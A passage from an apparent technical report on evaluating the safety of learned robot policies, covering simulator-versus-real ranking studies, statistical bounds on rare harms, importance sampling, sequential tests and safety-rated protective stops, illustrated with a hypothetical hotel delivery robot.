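| Task | Trained on simulated data: simulated / real success | Trained on real data: simulated / real success |
|---|---|---|
| Store a marker in a drawer | 60% / 20% | 20% / 60% |
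| Throw away trash | 48% / 20% | 4% / 48% |
| Stack dishes | 88% / 96% | 64% / 100% |

In the first two tasks, each version did better in the setting its training data came from, simulated or real. In all three tasks, the simulator also ranked the two versions in the wrong order, placing the one trained on simulated data above the one that did better on the real robot. The same reversal appears for π0 in two tasks, and in the third its two versions tied in the simulator. The high correlations in the main study came from comparing policies that had all been trained on real data.

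A hotel group that wants to know whether real demonstrations are worth their cost has to compare a version trained with them and a version trained in simulation on the real robot. A simulator could easily give the wrong answer, because it would test the second version in the same environment where it was trained.

*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question, whether a simulator can show which of two policies a developer should deploy. The study compared two versions of π0.5 on three tasks in each of three scenes, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. The policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of the nine comparisons. Guessing would do that well only about once in fifty attempts. However, the simulated success rates were off by an average of 31.4 percentage points.

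The single miss is less serious than it looks because the real trials don't establish which policy is better. The robot succeeded in 8 of 20 trials with one policy and 7 of 20 with the other. The simulator was wrong to show a large difference between them, with success rates of 37.5% and 73.75%.

Their simulator also attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it. This stops objects creeping out of the gripper, an artefact of the physics software, but Nishizawa and colleagues acknowledge that it suppresses failures caused by slipping. Such a simulator could correctly rank hotel policies by how often they reach the right bottle without ever showing a robot drop one and injure a guest.

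They also damaged the scenes on purpose to see how much visual quality matters. Adding holes or floating specks to the background reduced the correct choices from eight to seven. Rebuilding the scenes after removing a random 30% of the source images reduced them to six. But standard image-quality scores could not identify the scenes that gave wrong rankings. The best score classified 32 of 45 cases correctly, while assuming that every scene was reliable would have been right in 35. A realistic picture is therefore weak evidence that a simulator's rankings are right.

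### A simulator checked elsewhere

Simulated and real results that agree in one laboratory may not agree in another. SIMPLER's developers had shown that a carefully matched simulator can rank real policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026; VLA stands for vision-language-action) retested SIMPLER along with two other simulators, REALM and VLA-Arena. Five policies attempted nine table-top tasks in 1,115 real trials and 11,800 simulated ones. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the objects and the wording of the instruction.

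They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which compares the policies' ranks instead of their scores. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. SIMPLER averaged 0.40, VLA-Arena 0.575 and REALM 0.70. A random ordering of five policies scores at least 0.4 about one time in four.

Results differed widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the appearance changed. Unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most on the real robot, whereas in VLA-Arena, moving the objects reduced it far more than unfamiliar objects did. A developer relying on VLA-Arena would therefore have worked on layouts while the robot kept failing on new objects.

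These figures are uncertain because the researchers ran five real trials per policy, task and type of change, or about 45 for each policy's score under one type of change. At a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, which could reverse the ranking of two similar policies. The SIMPLER comparison also left out unfamiliar objects and covered only seven of the nine tasks. The study supports rechecking a simulator in each new setup more strongly than it supports ranking SIMPLER below the other two.

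Training the policies further on a few simulated demonstrations raised REALM's rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real weaknesses less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulated scenes.

### Simulators learned from video

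A *learned video simulator* is a neural network, trained on recordings of robots, that generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's commands. It contains no physics equations. The policy chooses its next command from the generated images, and the cycle repeats. The simulator needs only one starting image from each camera, so nobody has to measure a room or model an object.

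*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started such a simulator from images recorded in RoboArena, a large set of real-world robot evaluations. Running eight policies in the simulator produced 4,186 videos of about 30 seconds each, which a vision-language model scored from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The correlation with the policies' real-world scores was 0.989, and the rank correlation was 0.970. The evaluation took about 100 hours on a single high-end processor.

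This result is impressive for sorting eight policies by general ability, but much less useful for safety. An object may vanish halfway through a generated video, so Jeon and colleagues had the scoring model credit progress made before such errors. This is fair for comparing policies, but the scores aren't success rates and don't count broken rules. The videos also contain no force data, so they can't show how hard a gripper presses on a hand.

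Hickok cites a separate finding that publicly released video simulators often predict success when the real robot is known to have failed. A plausible cause is that training recordings show many more successes than failures, so a hand that closes near a cup usually ends up holding it. If this raises every policy's score by about the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. But it makes the simulator less useful for safety testing, because it hides failures that testers need to find.

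### Counting broken rules separately

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated household tasks for a single robot arm. Each task has a safety rule separate from its goal, so a policy can succeed or fail at the task, and do either safely or unsafely. The tasks fall into six families: taking an object out of clutter, putting one into a cabinet, stacking, putting a lid on a container before moving it, closing a jar before lifting it, and cleaning a dirty container before pouring food into it.

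The researchers write the rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Two operators are enough:

G ¬toppled

¬lifted W closed

G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the first rule forbids toppling an object at any time. W means "until", so the second rule requires the jar to stay down until it is closed, or for the whole trial if nobody closes it. For the hotel robot, a similar pair of rules might require at least 30 cm between the robot and a guest at every step, and forbid extending the arm until the wheels have stopped.

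Software converts each rule into a *monitor*, a small program with a few possible states. At every step, the monitor reads facts such as contacts and positions from the simulator and updates its state. If the rule is broken, the monitor enters a "violated" state that it cannot leave. The monitor never interferes with the robot. The result doesn't depend on a person's or language model's opinion, and the log shows which rule failed and when.

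Peng and colleagues trained four policies on safe demonstrations and then tested them. They also tested three of the four as originally released. The trained policies broke a safety rule in 6% to 21% of their successful trials. After this training, π0 and π0.5 had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but π0 broke rules in 23.8% of all trials and π0.5 in 17.5%.

The untrained policies looked safe for a bad reason. They avoided violations in 78% to 83% of trials but completed at most 1.8% of tasks. Between half and four-fifths of their apparently safe trials were ones in which the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

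violation rate = share of trials with contact × violation rate among those trials

| Policy | Trials with contact | Violation rate among those | Overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as released | 41% | 54% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, trained | 84% | 21% | 17.5% |
| π0, as released | 56% | 30% | 16.7% |
| π0, trained | 96% | 25% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33% | 51% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, trained | 89% | 42% | 37.3% |

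SmolVLA's violation rate fell among trials with contact, but its overall violation rate more than doubled because it made contact in far more trials. The first rate measures how carefully the policy acts, and the second how often something goes wrong. A hotel developer should report close passes per encounter with a guest as well as per delivery, because a robot that waits at its charging station all day has no close passes.

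### Violation rates that did not transfer

Peng and colleagues then tested three of the trained policies on a real arm. They used one clutter scene and one cabinet scene, each in its familiar form and with changes to the target's appearance or the objects' positions. They ran 30 simulated and 30 real trials for each of the twelve combinations of policy, scene and condition. In the cabinet task, the robot only had to open the drawer and keep its path clear.

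Across the twelve combinations, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.09 for violations. The counts behind the second figure, out of 30 trials, are:

| Scene | π0.5: simulated → real | π0: simulated → real | GR00T N1.6: simulated → real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 → 17 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 16 |
| Cabinet, familiar | 6 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 21 |
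| Cabinet, changed | 4 → 19 | 6 → 14 | 9 → 4 |

In the changed clutter scene, the simulator recorded no violations, while the real robot broke the rule in 53 of 90 trials. In the changed cabinet scene, the simulator ranked the three policies in the reverse of their real-world order.

Small samples can't explain most of this. At a true rate p, the standard error of a rate measured over n trials is

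√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 30 trials, the standard error of a measured violation rate is about 5 percentage points when the true rate is 10%, and it is largest, at about 9 points, when the true rate is 50%. The gap between 0 and 20 violations in 30 trials is 67 points, far more than random error would be likely to produce. Random error also pulls correlations towards zero, but with these counts it would lower a true correlation of 0.9 only to about 0.8.

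The correlation of 0.09 is imprecise because it comes from only twelve points. The usual 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, and it should be wider because the points share three policies and two scenes. Simulated and real violations may therefore be related, but a correlation as strong as the one for success is unlikely.

Differences between the two experiments are a more serious concern. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a glass 2 cm closer to the arm's path could turn a clean reach into a collision. The scoring also differed, with monitors judging the simulated trials from exact positions and the robot's operator judging the real ones by eye. If the operator counted a wobble too small to cross the monitor's threshold, the real rate would rise even if the robot behaved the same way.

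The clutter results suggest a problem with the simulated tests as well. No policy broke the clutter rule in any of the more than 5,000 trials of the main simulated benchmark, even though some policies failed at most other things. Perhaps the simulated objects were too hard to knock over, or the monitor's definition of toppling was too lenient. Whatever the cause, these results can't show which policy is safer, because every policy passed.

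Violations may also be harder to predict than success because they depend on finer physical details. Whether the arm reaches the right object depends mostly on vision and large movements, but whether a neighbouring object falls depends on its weight, the friction under it and a few millimetres of clearance. In Hickok's real trials, a nudge could push the light plastic bin too far, which fits this explanation.

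Simulation predicted the types of failure better than their frequency. GR00T sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. In another experiment, Hickok trained one policy only on simulated data and another only on real data, then classified their failures on tasks that involved positioning objects. With familiar objects, imprecise placement caused 62% of the simulated failures and 69% of the real ones. A simulator can therefore help reveal what might go wrong, even when it doesn't reliably predict how often.

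ManiGuard's real-world trials were a single study of two table-top scenes. The arm stood in one place, no person was within reach, and the rules protected objects. How closely a robot passes someone in a corridor depends less on fine contact and more on how people walk. A simulator might therefore predict close passes better than it predicts toppling, but it might do worse if its simulated guests always step aside. None of these studies measured how well simulators predict close passes.

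### Checking the hotel's own simulator

The hotel developer can check whether the simulator predicts real behaviour by testing the four versions of the policy in the invented table. Each version drives the same routes in the simulator and in a closed corridor, where staff follow the same written instructions as the simulated guests. Ceiling cameras record positions in the corridor, so the same monitor program can count close passes there and in the simulator. This removes the difference in scoring that weakens the ManiGuard comparison.

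The versions should differ in how carefully they drive, because a correlation means little if they all behave alike. Including a deliberately careless version that brakes late gives the simulator an easy test. If that version's simulated close passes don't clearly differ from the others', the simulator can't be trusted to detect smaller differences. In real trials, the careless version should run at low speed past padded dummies instead of staff.

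In the invented results, A has the highest simulated success rate, but it passes too close to guests in 12% of real trials, a problem that does not show up in the simulator. The developer could reasonably use the simulator to drop C and D, which complete far fewer deliveries both in simulation and in reality, but would need real trials in the corridor to choose between A and B and to measure the violation rate. Methods such as SureSim, which use paired real trials to correct for an imperfect simulator, might still reduce the number of real trials needed.

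The developer should repeat the comparison after replacing the simulator's physics, moving to a hotel with different floors, or changing the source of the training data. In Ranawaka and colleagues' results, changing only the source of the training data reversed the ranking.

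## Working out how much real testing a safety claim needs

Simulators have so far been poor at predicting violations of safety rules, so a safety claim needs trials on the real robot. The number of trials depends mostly on how rare the harm has to be. A few hundred can support a useful claim about close passes, but a claim about injuries may need more hours of testing than a hotel's robots will ever work.

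### The bound after a run without harm

Suppose a robot completes n trials and harms nobody. If p is the true chance of harm in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation p ≈ 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm, because a robot with a higher rate would complete n trials without harm less than 5% of the time.

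| Trials, all without harm | 95% upper bound | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.01% |

Most robotics studies base their success rates on only about 20 to 40 real trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A robot that harms someone in nearly one trial in ten could still complete thirty trials without harming anyone.

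At 600 deliveries a day, the hotel fleet would complete 30,000 in 50 days, while a single prototype would take almost three years. Even after 30,000 deliveries, the safety claim is weak, because the fleet makes 219,000 deliveries a year and harm in 1 in 10,000 would mean about 22 injured people a year.

A robot also has to be much safer than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true rate of harm is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing the required trials without harm. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

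### The same calculation in hours

For injuries it is easier to count hours. If λ is the rate of harm per hour, the chance of T hours without harm is e^(−λT), and the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/T. One harm-free year of the hotel fleet gives

3 / 73,000 hours ≈ 4 per 100,000 hours

At that rate the fleet would injure three people in an average year, so a year without injuries can't rule out a robot that dangerous. Showing a rate below 1 per million hours takes 3 million injury-free hours, which the fleet would need 41 years to complete. If one injury occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the test takes 65 years.

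Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the limit in another way. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system runs for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one harm-free year, this observer should give only even odds on a second.

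Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers in the United States. Human drivers there caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on that measure.

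The hotel developer can likewise test a claim about a more common event. To show that the robot comes within 30 cm of a guest in less than 1% of encounters, a team needs 300 encounters with no such close pass, which it can stage in a week or two. But this wouldn't show how many close passes end in an injury.

### When the calculated bound is too low

The formula assumes independent trials, unchanged software and conditions like those in service, and real tests seldom meet all of these fully.

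Suppose the developer runs 300 trials, 30 in each of ten corridors, and the robot fails only in corridors where a mirror faces the lift. All the trials in one corridor then have the same outcome, so the 300 trials give no more information than ten, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. Real trials usually fall somewhere between full independence and this complete dependence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that successive decisions by the same software may depend on each other, so independence is an approximation at best. Developers can reduce this problem by testing with more corridors, days and people, and fewer repeats of each.

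Software updates cause a different problem. If the developer updates the policy every month, each version works only about 6,100 hours, which supports a limit of roughly 49 injuries per 100,000 hours. Combining the hours from several months would give a better figure, but this assumes that no update made the robot more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. This applies especially to neural networks, because retraining can change behaviour in situations the developer didn't mean to affect.

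Test conditions can also be easier than real ones. Suppose 5% of the people the robot meets in service are small children, but all 300 trials use adult staff. The trials may support a limit of 1% on the rate of harm to adults, but they give no limit for children. If the robot harmed every child it met, the overall rate could be as high as 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%. The developer should either use child-sized dummies in 5% of the trials or exclude children from the claim, though the second option won't work for a hotel, which can't keep children out of its corridors.

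### Correcting many simulations with a few real trials

Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, uses a small number of real trials to correct the bias of a large number of simulated ones. For a policy's success rate, it works as follows:

1. The tester draws situations at random from those the robot will meet, and builds a simulated copy of each.
2. The policy runs in all the simulated copies.
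3. The tester picks some of the situations at random and runs the policy there on the real robot as well.
4. For each of these pairs, the tester subtracts the simulated score from the real one.
5. The average difference, which is the correction, is added to the average simulated score.

With n pairs and N further simulations, real scores Y and simulated scores f, the simplest version is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

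where the first sum covers the further simulations and the second covers the pairs.

Suppose the hotel robot completes 39 of 50 deliveries in the real corridors (0.78) and 45 of the same 50 in simulation (0.90). In 2,000 further simulated deliveries, its success rate is 0.88. Then

estimate = 0.88 + (0.78 − 0.90) = 0.76

The estimate is lower than the real result of 0.78 because the robot did slightly better in simulation on the 50 paired deliveries than on the other 2,000. SureSim's main version also includes the paired simulations in the simulated average, which here changes the estimate by less than 0.001.

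The method helps only if the correction varies less from trial to trial than the real scores do. Suppose the simulated and real outcomes differ in 8 of the 50 pairs, with only the simulated robot succeeding in 7 and only the real one in 1. The standard error of the estimate is then 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the 50 real trials alone, an improvement equivalent to running about 8 more real trials. If the outcomes instead differ in 12 pairs, 9 one way and 3 the other, the average success rates stay the same but the standard error rises to 6.8 points, so the developer would do better to use the real trials alone.

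Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for a grasp without a correct release. They used 60 pairs at a time. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, real and simulated scores correlated at about 0.7, and SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials otherwise needed for the same precision. For π0, with a correlation of 0.59, it saved over 20%. Extra simulations eventually stopped helping, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real trials.

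In another test, π0 started from three easier positions and averaged 0.98 in real trials. The correlation was −0.05. The correction had a variance of 0.029, about twice that of the real scores (0.014), so no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone.

Rare harms are probably similar, since nearly every real trial has the same outcome. If a robot harms someone once in 10,000 trials, 50 real trials will almost certainly contain no harm. If the paired simulations contain none either, the correction is zero and the estimate is the simulator's own rate. But 50 clean trials are consistent with a real harm rate of up to 5.8%. More simulation can narrow this range only if we assume the simulator predicts harm accurately, and ManiGuard's simulator missed all 53 real violations in one set of scenes.

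Simulation helps much more with measurements that vary in every trial. *Sim2Val* (2025) combined simulated and real driving data to estimate how close a self-driving car came to other road users at intersections. With a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real measurements, 138 real samples gave the same precision as 807 without the simulator. That simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, and a hotel's simulator might not achieve such a high correlation. Badithela and colleagues also found, in tests on artificial data, that intervals from this type of method can miss the true value too often. Even so, the hotel developer should record the closest distance in every encounter, because recording only "safe" or "unsafe" discards most of the information.

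### Simulating dangerous situations on purpose

Most runs in ordinary simulation are uneventful. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and about 280,000 to see 100.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If a situation has probability p(s) in service and q(s) in the test, each failure in it counts with weight p(s)/q(s):

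estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ [p(s)/q(s)] × [1 if the run fails, otherwise 0]

Suppose a child runs out of a doorway in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the developer includes this event in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs. Each run with a child has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If the robot hits the child in 50 runs and nobody in the other runs, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 collision in 10,000 encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 10,000 runs to produce one collision.

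The main statistical danger is a type of failure that the developer didn't think of. In the example, each of the 500 ordinary runs has a weight of about 2, so one collision among them would raise the estimate from 1 to 21 in 10,000. Even with no collisions in those runs, the collision rate in ordinary encounters could still be as high as 0.6%, sixty times the estimate. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) also warns that the method can fail when the test situations don't cover the real ones well. Including some ordinary runs, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does, limits the weights and gives unexpected failures a chance to appear, but it doesn't make a small number of ordinary runs sufficient.

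The estimate also depends on how often children really run out of doorways, and on whether the simulated robot hits the child as often as the real one would. No simulation can supply either. If the true figure for children running out is 1 in 200, the collision rate is five times the estimate. Importance sampling estimates the simulator's failure rate with fewer runs, but it doesn't correct that rate if the simulator is wrong.

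Finding many failures also may not improve safety much. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such faults may reduce risk less than removing one that causes a failure every five years. The hotel developer should therefore score simulated failures on the same scales as the hazards before deciding which to fix first.

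### Near misses as stand-ins for injuries

Close passes are far more common than injuries, so a fleet can measure their rate within days. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of road-safety methods, explains that counting near misses doesn't by itself show how likely a crash is. One way to estimate an injury rate from close passes is *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small measurements. The analyst fits a curve to the closest encounters and extends it to the point of contact. The review describes studies that applied this method to data from self-driving cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate short-term crash risk.

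Suppose that, in every 100,000 encounters, the hotel robots come within 30 cm of a guest 1,000 times, within 20 cm 100 times and within 10 cm 10 times. Approaches become ten times rarer with each 10 cm closer to the guest, so extending the trend to 0 cm gives an estimate of one contact per 100,000 encounters.

This prediction holds only if contacts happen for the same reason as close passes. Most close passes might happen because the robot detects the guest but brakes a little late. If in another 2 of 100,000 encounters it fails to detect the guest and drives into them, there are three contacts instead of one. The number of encounters within 10 cm rises only from 10 to 12, which is well within normal variation. Failing to detect a person is the highest-ranked hazard in the hotel, and close passes may give little warning of it.

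Near misses are more useful as a warning than as a measure of injuries. If close passes double after an update, the hotel has good reason to withdraw the update without waiting for an injury. If close passes halve, injuries may have fallen too, but the developer shouldn't claim that injuries have halved. Some contacts cause no injury, so estimating injuries from contacts also requires evidence about speed, force and who was hit.

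### Stopping a test early

Developers like to check results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes false findings more likely with ordinary statistical tests. If two versions of a policy are equally good and the developer applies a 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of trials, the chance of wrongly declaring a difference is about 14% rather than 5%.

*Sequential tests* require stronger evidence at each look at the results, so that the total risk of error stays at 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for comparing two robot policies by success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to more detailed scores, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends it to ranking policies. *AnyRank* also criticises much robotics research for using methods that are accurate only for large samples, even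 though hardware tests are often too small for them.

A sequential test is a good way for the hotel to choose between versions A and B, which came too close to guests in 12% and 4% of real trials respectively. A fixed plan needs about 180 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. A sequential test could well end sooner if the difference is as large as it looks, which would give the robot fewer chances to hit a member of staff.

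Sequential testing can't shorten the run of harm-free trials needed to support a claim that harm is rare. A robot that harms someone in 1 of every 10,000 trials on average has more than a 5% chance of completing any run shorter than about 30,000 trials without harm, no matter when the tester checks the results. Stopping early saves time mainly when the robot is unsafe. If it harms someone in 1 of every 1,000 trials, the first harm comes after about 1,000 trials on average, and the developer can stop there and look for the cause.

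A developer might instead call that harm bad luck and ask for more trials. Suppose the developer originally planned to accept the robot after 30,000 trials without harm, but now will also accept it if there is only one harm in about 47,400 trials in total. Either rule alone has a 5% risk of accepting a robot whose true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000 trials. Using the longer test as a second chance raises that risk to 7.6%. The developer should decide before testing begins what to do if a harm occurs.

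### Pooling hours from many fleets

Forty-one hotel fleets of the same size would collect 3 million hours in one year, so a claim of less than 1 injury per million hours is feasible for a large operator or an industry-wide database. Some stricter claims would still be infeasible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a system that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

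Pooling gives an average injury rate across the hotels, which can be low even if one hotel is dangerous. Suppose 40 of the fleets work in business hotels and one in a family resort, and none injures anyone. The pooled data put an upper limit of 1 injury per million hours on the average rate. But the resort has contributed only 73,000 hours, so its own rate could still be 40 per million. An operator should report results separately for places with different guests, floors and layouts, even though each group's data then support a weaker claim.

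Safety evidence from one place can partly count in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much for a self-driving car moving from winter to summer conditions. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, along with some confidence in the car's safety in each season. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. This ratio depends on the assumptions, so a hotel group can't just copy it. Evidence from business hotels would count for less at a family resort, because there is good reason to expect the resort to be harder.

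The quality of the records matters as well as the number of hours. Salako and Muhammad show that logs with too little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, a log that records only "braking error" doesn't distinguish needless stops from failures to stop. It is also hard to tell which stops were needless, because the stop itself changed what happened next. Hotels would need to keep enough sensor data from before each stop to work out whether the robot would otherwise have hit someone.

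### Counting evidence from before the trials

The calculations so far don't take good design into account. A Bayesian argument does, by starting with a belief about the failure rate based partly on the design, then updating it with the test results. But a precise starting belief usually contains assumptions nobody can defend.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. The assessor gives a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε. The method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, then finds the starting belief that fits this statement but gives the least favourable conclusion. After T hours without harm, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit p is at least

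θ / ( θ + (1 − θ) e^(−(p − ε)T) )

In this worst case, the rate is either exactly ε or just above the limit, which makes the two values as hard as possible to tell apart.

For the hotel fleet, let the limit be 1 injury per million hours and the goal 1 per 100 million. Reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Harm-free hours needed | Years of the hotel fleet |
|---|---|---|
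| 90% | 755,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.97 million | 41 |
| 10% | 5.19 million | 71 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for deaths caused by self-driving cars. Strong confidence reduced the required distance from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million, while weak confidence raised it to 476 million.

One objection is that the developer can save 31 years of testing by writing 90% instead of 50%. If the developer publishes the figure with its reasons and repeats the calculation with lower ones, readers can examine the choice, but it may still be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical that ordinary development can justify very strong beliefs. In their example, a thousand hours of testing can show a typical time to failure of a million hours essentially only if the developer believed that figure from the start. The conservative method does prevent one kind of overclaiming,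 because no number of clean hours can support a limit stricter than the goal itself.

The testing needed after a change also depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the change has not increased the danger. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous needs another 19 million miles without a death there, while one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

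Staged release reduces how much an assessor must believe at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this argument for aircraft, where regulators need enough confidence for a small fleet's first six months, and experience from those months then supports a larger fleet. The people near the first machines accept the risk when the evidence is weakest, so the argument is easier to defend for a few supervised robots than for a whole hotel group.

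A developer is unlikely to justify 90% confidence with the learned policy alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simpler safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods and estimate how rarely they fail. For the hotel robot, such a subsystem could support strong confidence that the robot won't hit people its sensors detect. It would not help show that the robot is safe when a bottle slips from its gripper or when its sensors miss a person.

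## Protecting people when the learned policy is wrong

Robot makers usually guard against a mistaken policy with a *safety function*, a part of the machine that is meant to prevent injury and can overrule the policy. On the hotel robot, a laser scanner near the floor measures the distance to everything around it. If anything comes too close, a small separate controller brakes the wheels, whatever the policy commands. This is called a *protective stop*. The controller follows a few fixed rules that an engineer can read, and it connects to the brakes without going through the computer that runs the policy.

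### Performance levels and what they leave out

A safety-rated scanner differs from an ordinary one mainly in how it handles its own faults. It tests itself continually and triggers a stop if a test fails. Standards grade each safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when somebody needs it. These grades, the *performance levels*, run from a to e. The ranges below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide by a maker of safety scanners, and the last column applies them to the hotel fleet's 73,000 hours a year:

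| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected per year in the hotel fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.7 to 7 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07 to 0.2 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.007 to 0.07 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.0007 to 0.007 |

These ranges date from the 2006 edition of the standard. The 2023 edition renamed the measure without changing it technically, according to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers.

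Omron requires performance level d for detecting people with its LD mobile robots and lists a dangerous failure rate of 6.33 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, a fleet like the hotel's would have one dangerous failure in about 22 years. The sensor maker SICK suggests in *What are performance levels?* that a small, slow mobile robot would probably need a lower level.

Engineers calculate a safety system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, the number of independent channels and the share of faults that its self-tests find. A maker can therefore claim less than one failure in a million hours without running millions of hours of trials.

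The calculated failure rate covers faults in the safety function itself, such as a dead laser or a stuck relay. It excludes cases where every component works but the policy steers the robot at a guest, or the scanner's beam passes above a guest lying on the floor.

For a rough estimate, suppose the hotel robots meet one guest per delivery, and the policy drives at the guest in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. The protective stop then has to work about 22 times a year. If it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a daily check finds any fault so that faults last five working hours on average, the chance that the stop is out of order when needed is 5 in a million. The fleet would then have one such collision in about 9,000 years. But if 1 in 100 of those guests is somewhere the scanner cannot detect, the fleet would have one collision every four to five years, and upgrading the scanner from level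 d to level e would not change that.

### How early the robot must brake

In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it, so the distance it must keep depends on its speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition of the standard for a hazard that moves:

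S = K × T + S_M + D_DS + Z

S_M = v₀ × T − (d/2) × t_m² + (a/2) × t_s²

K is the speed at which the person approaches, and T is the time from detection to standstill. S_M is the distance the robot covers in that time, starting at speed v₀ and braking with deceleration d for time t_m. The term with acceleration a allows for a robot that is still accelerating during the controller's reaction time, t_s. D_DS allows for a person's reach, and Z allows for measurement errors and weakening brakes.

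Let the guest walk at 1.6 m/s, the standard's value, towards a hotel robot already at its top speed of 1.0 m/s, so that a is zero. The reaction time is 0.2 s, and the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s²:

T = 0.2 + 1.0/1.5 = 0.87 s

K × T = 1.6 × 0.87 = 1.39 m

S_M = 1.0 × 0.87 − 0.75 × 0.67² = 0.53 m

S = 1.92 m, before the allowances for reach and error

An engineer who used the formula for a fixed machine would leave out S_M and set the distance 53 cm too short.

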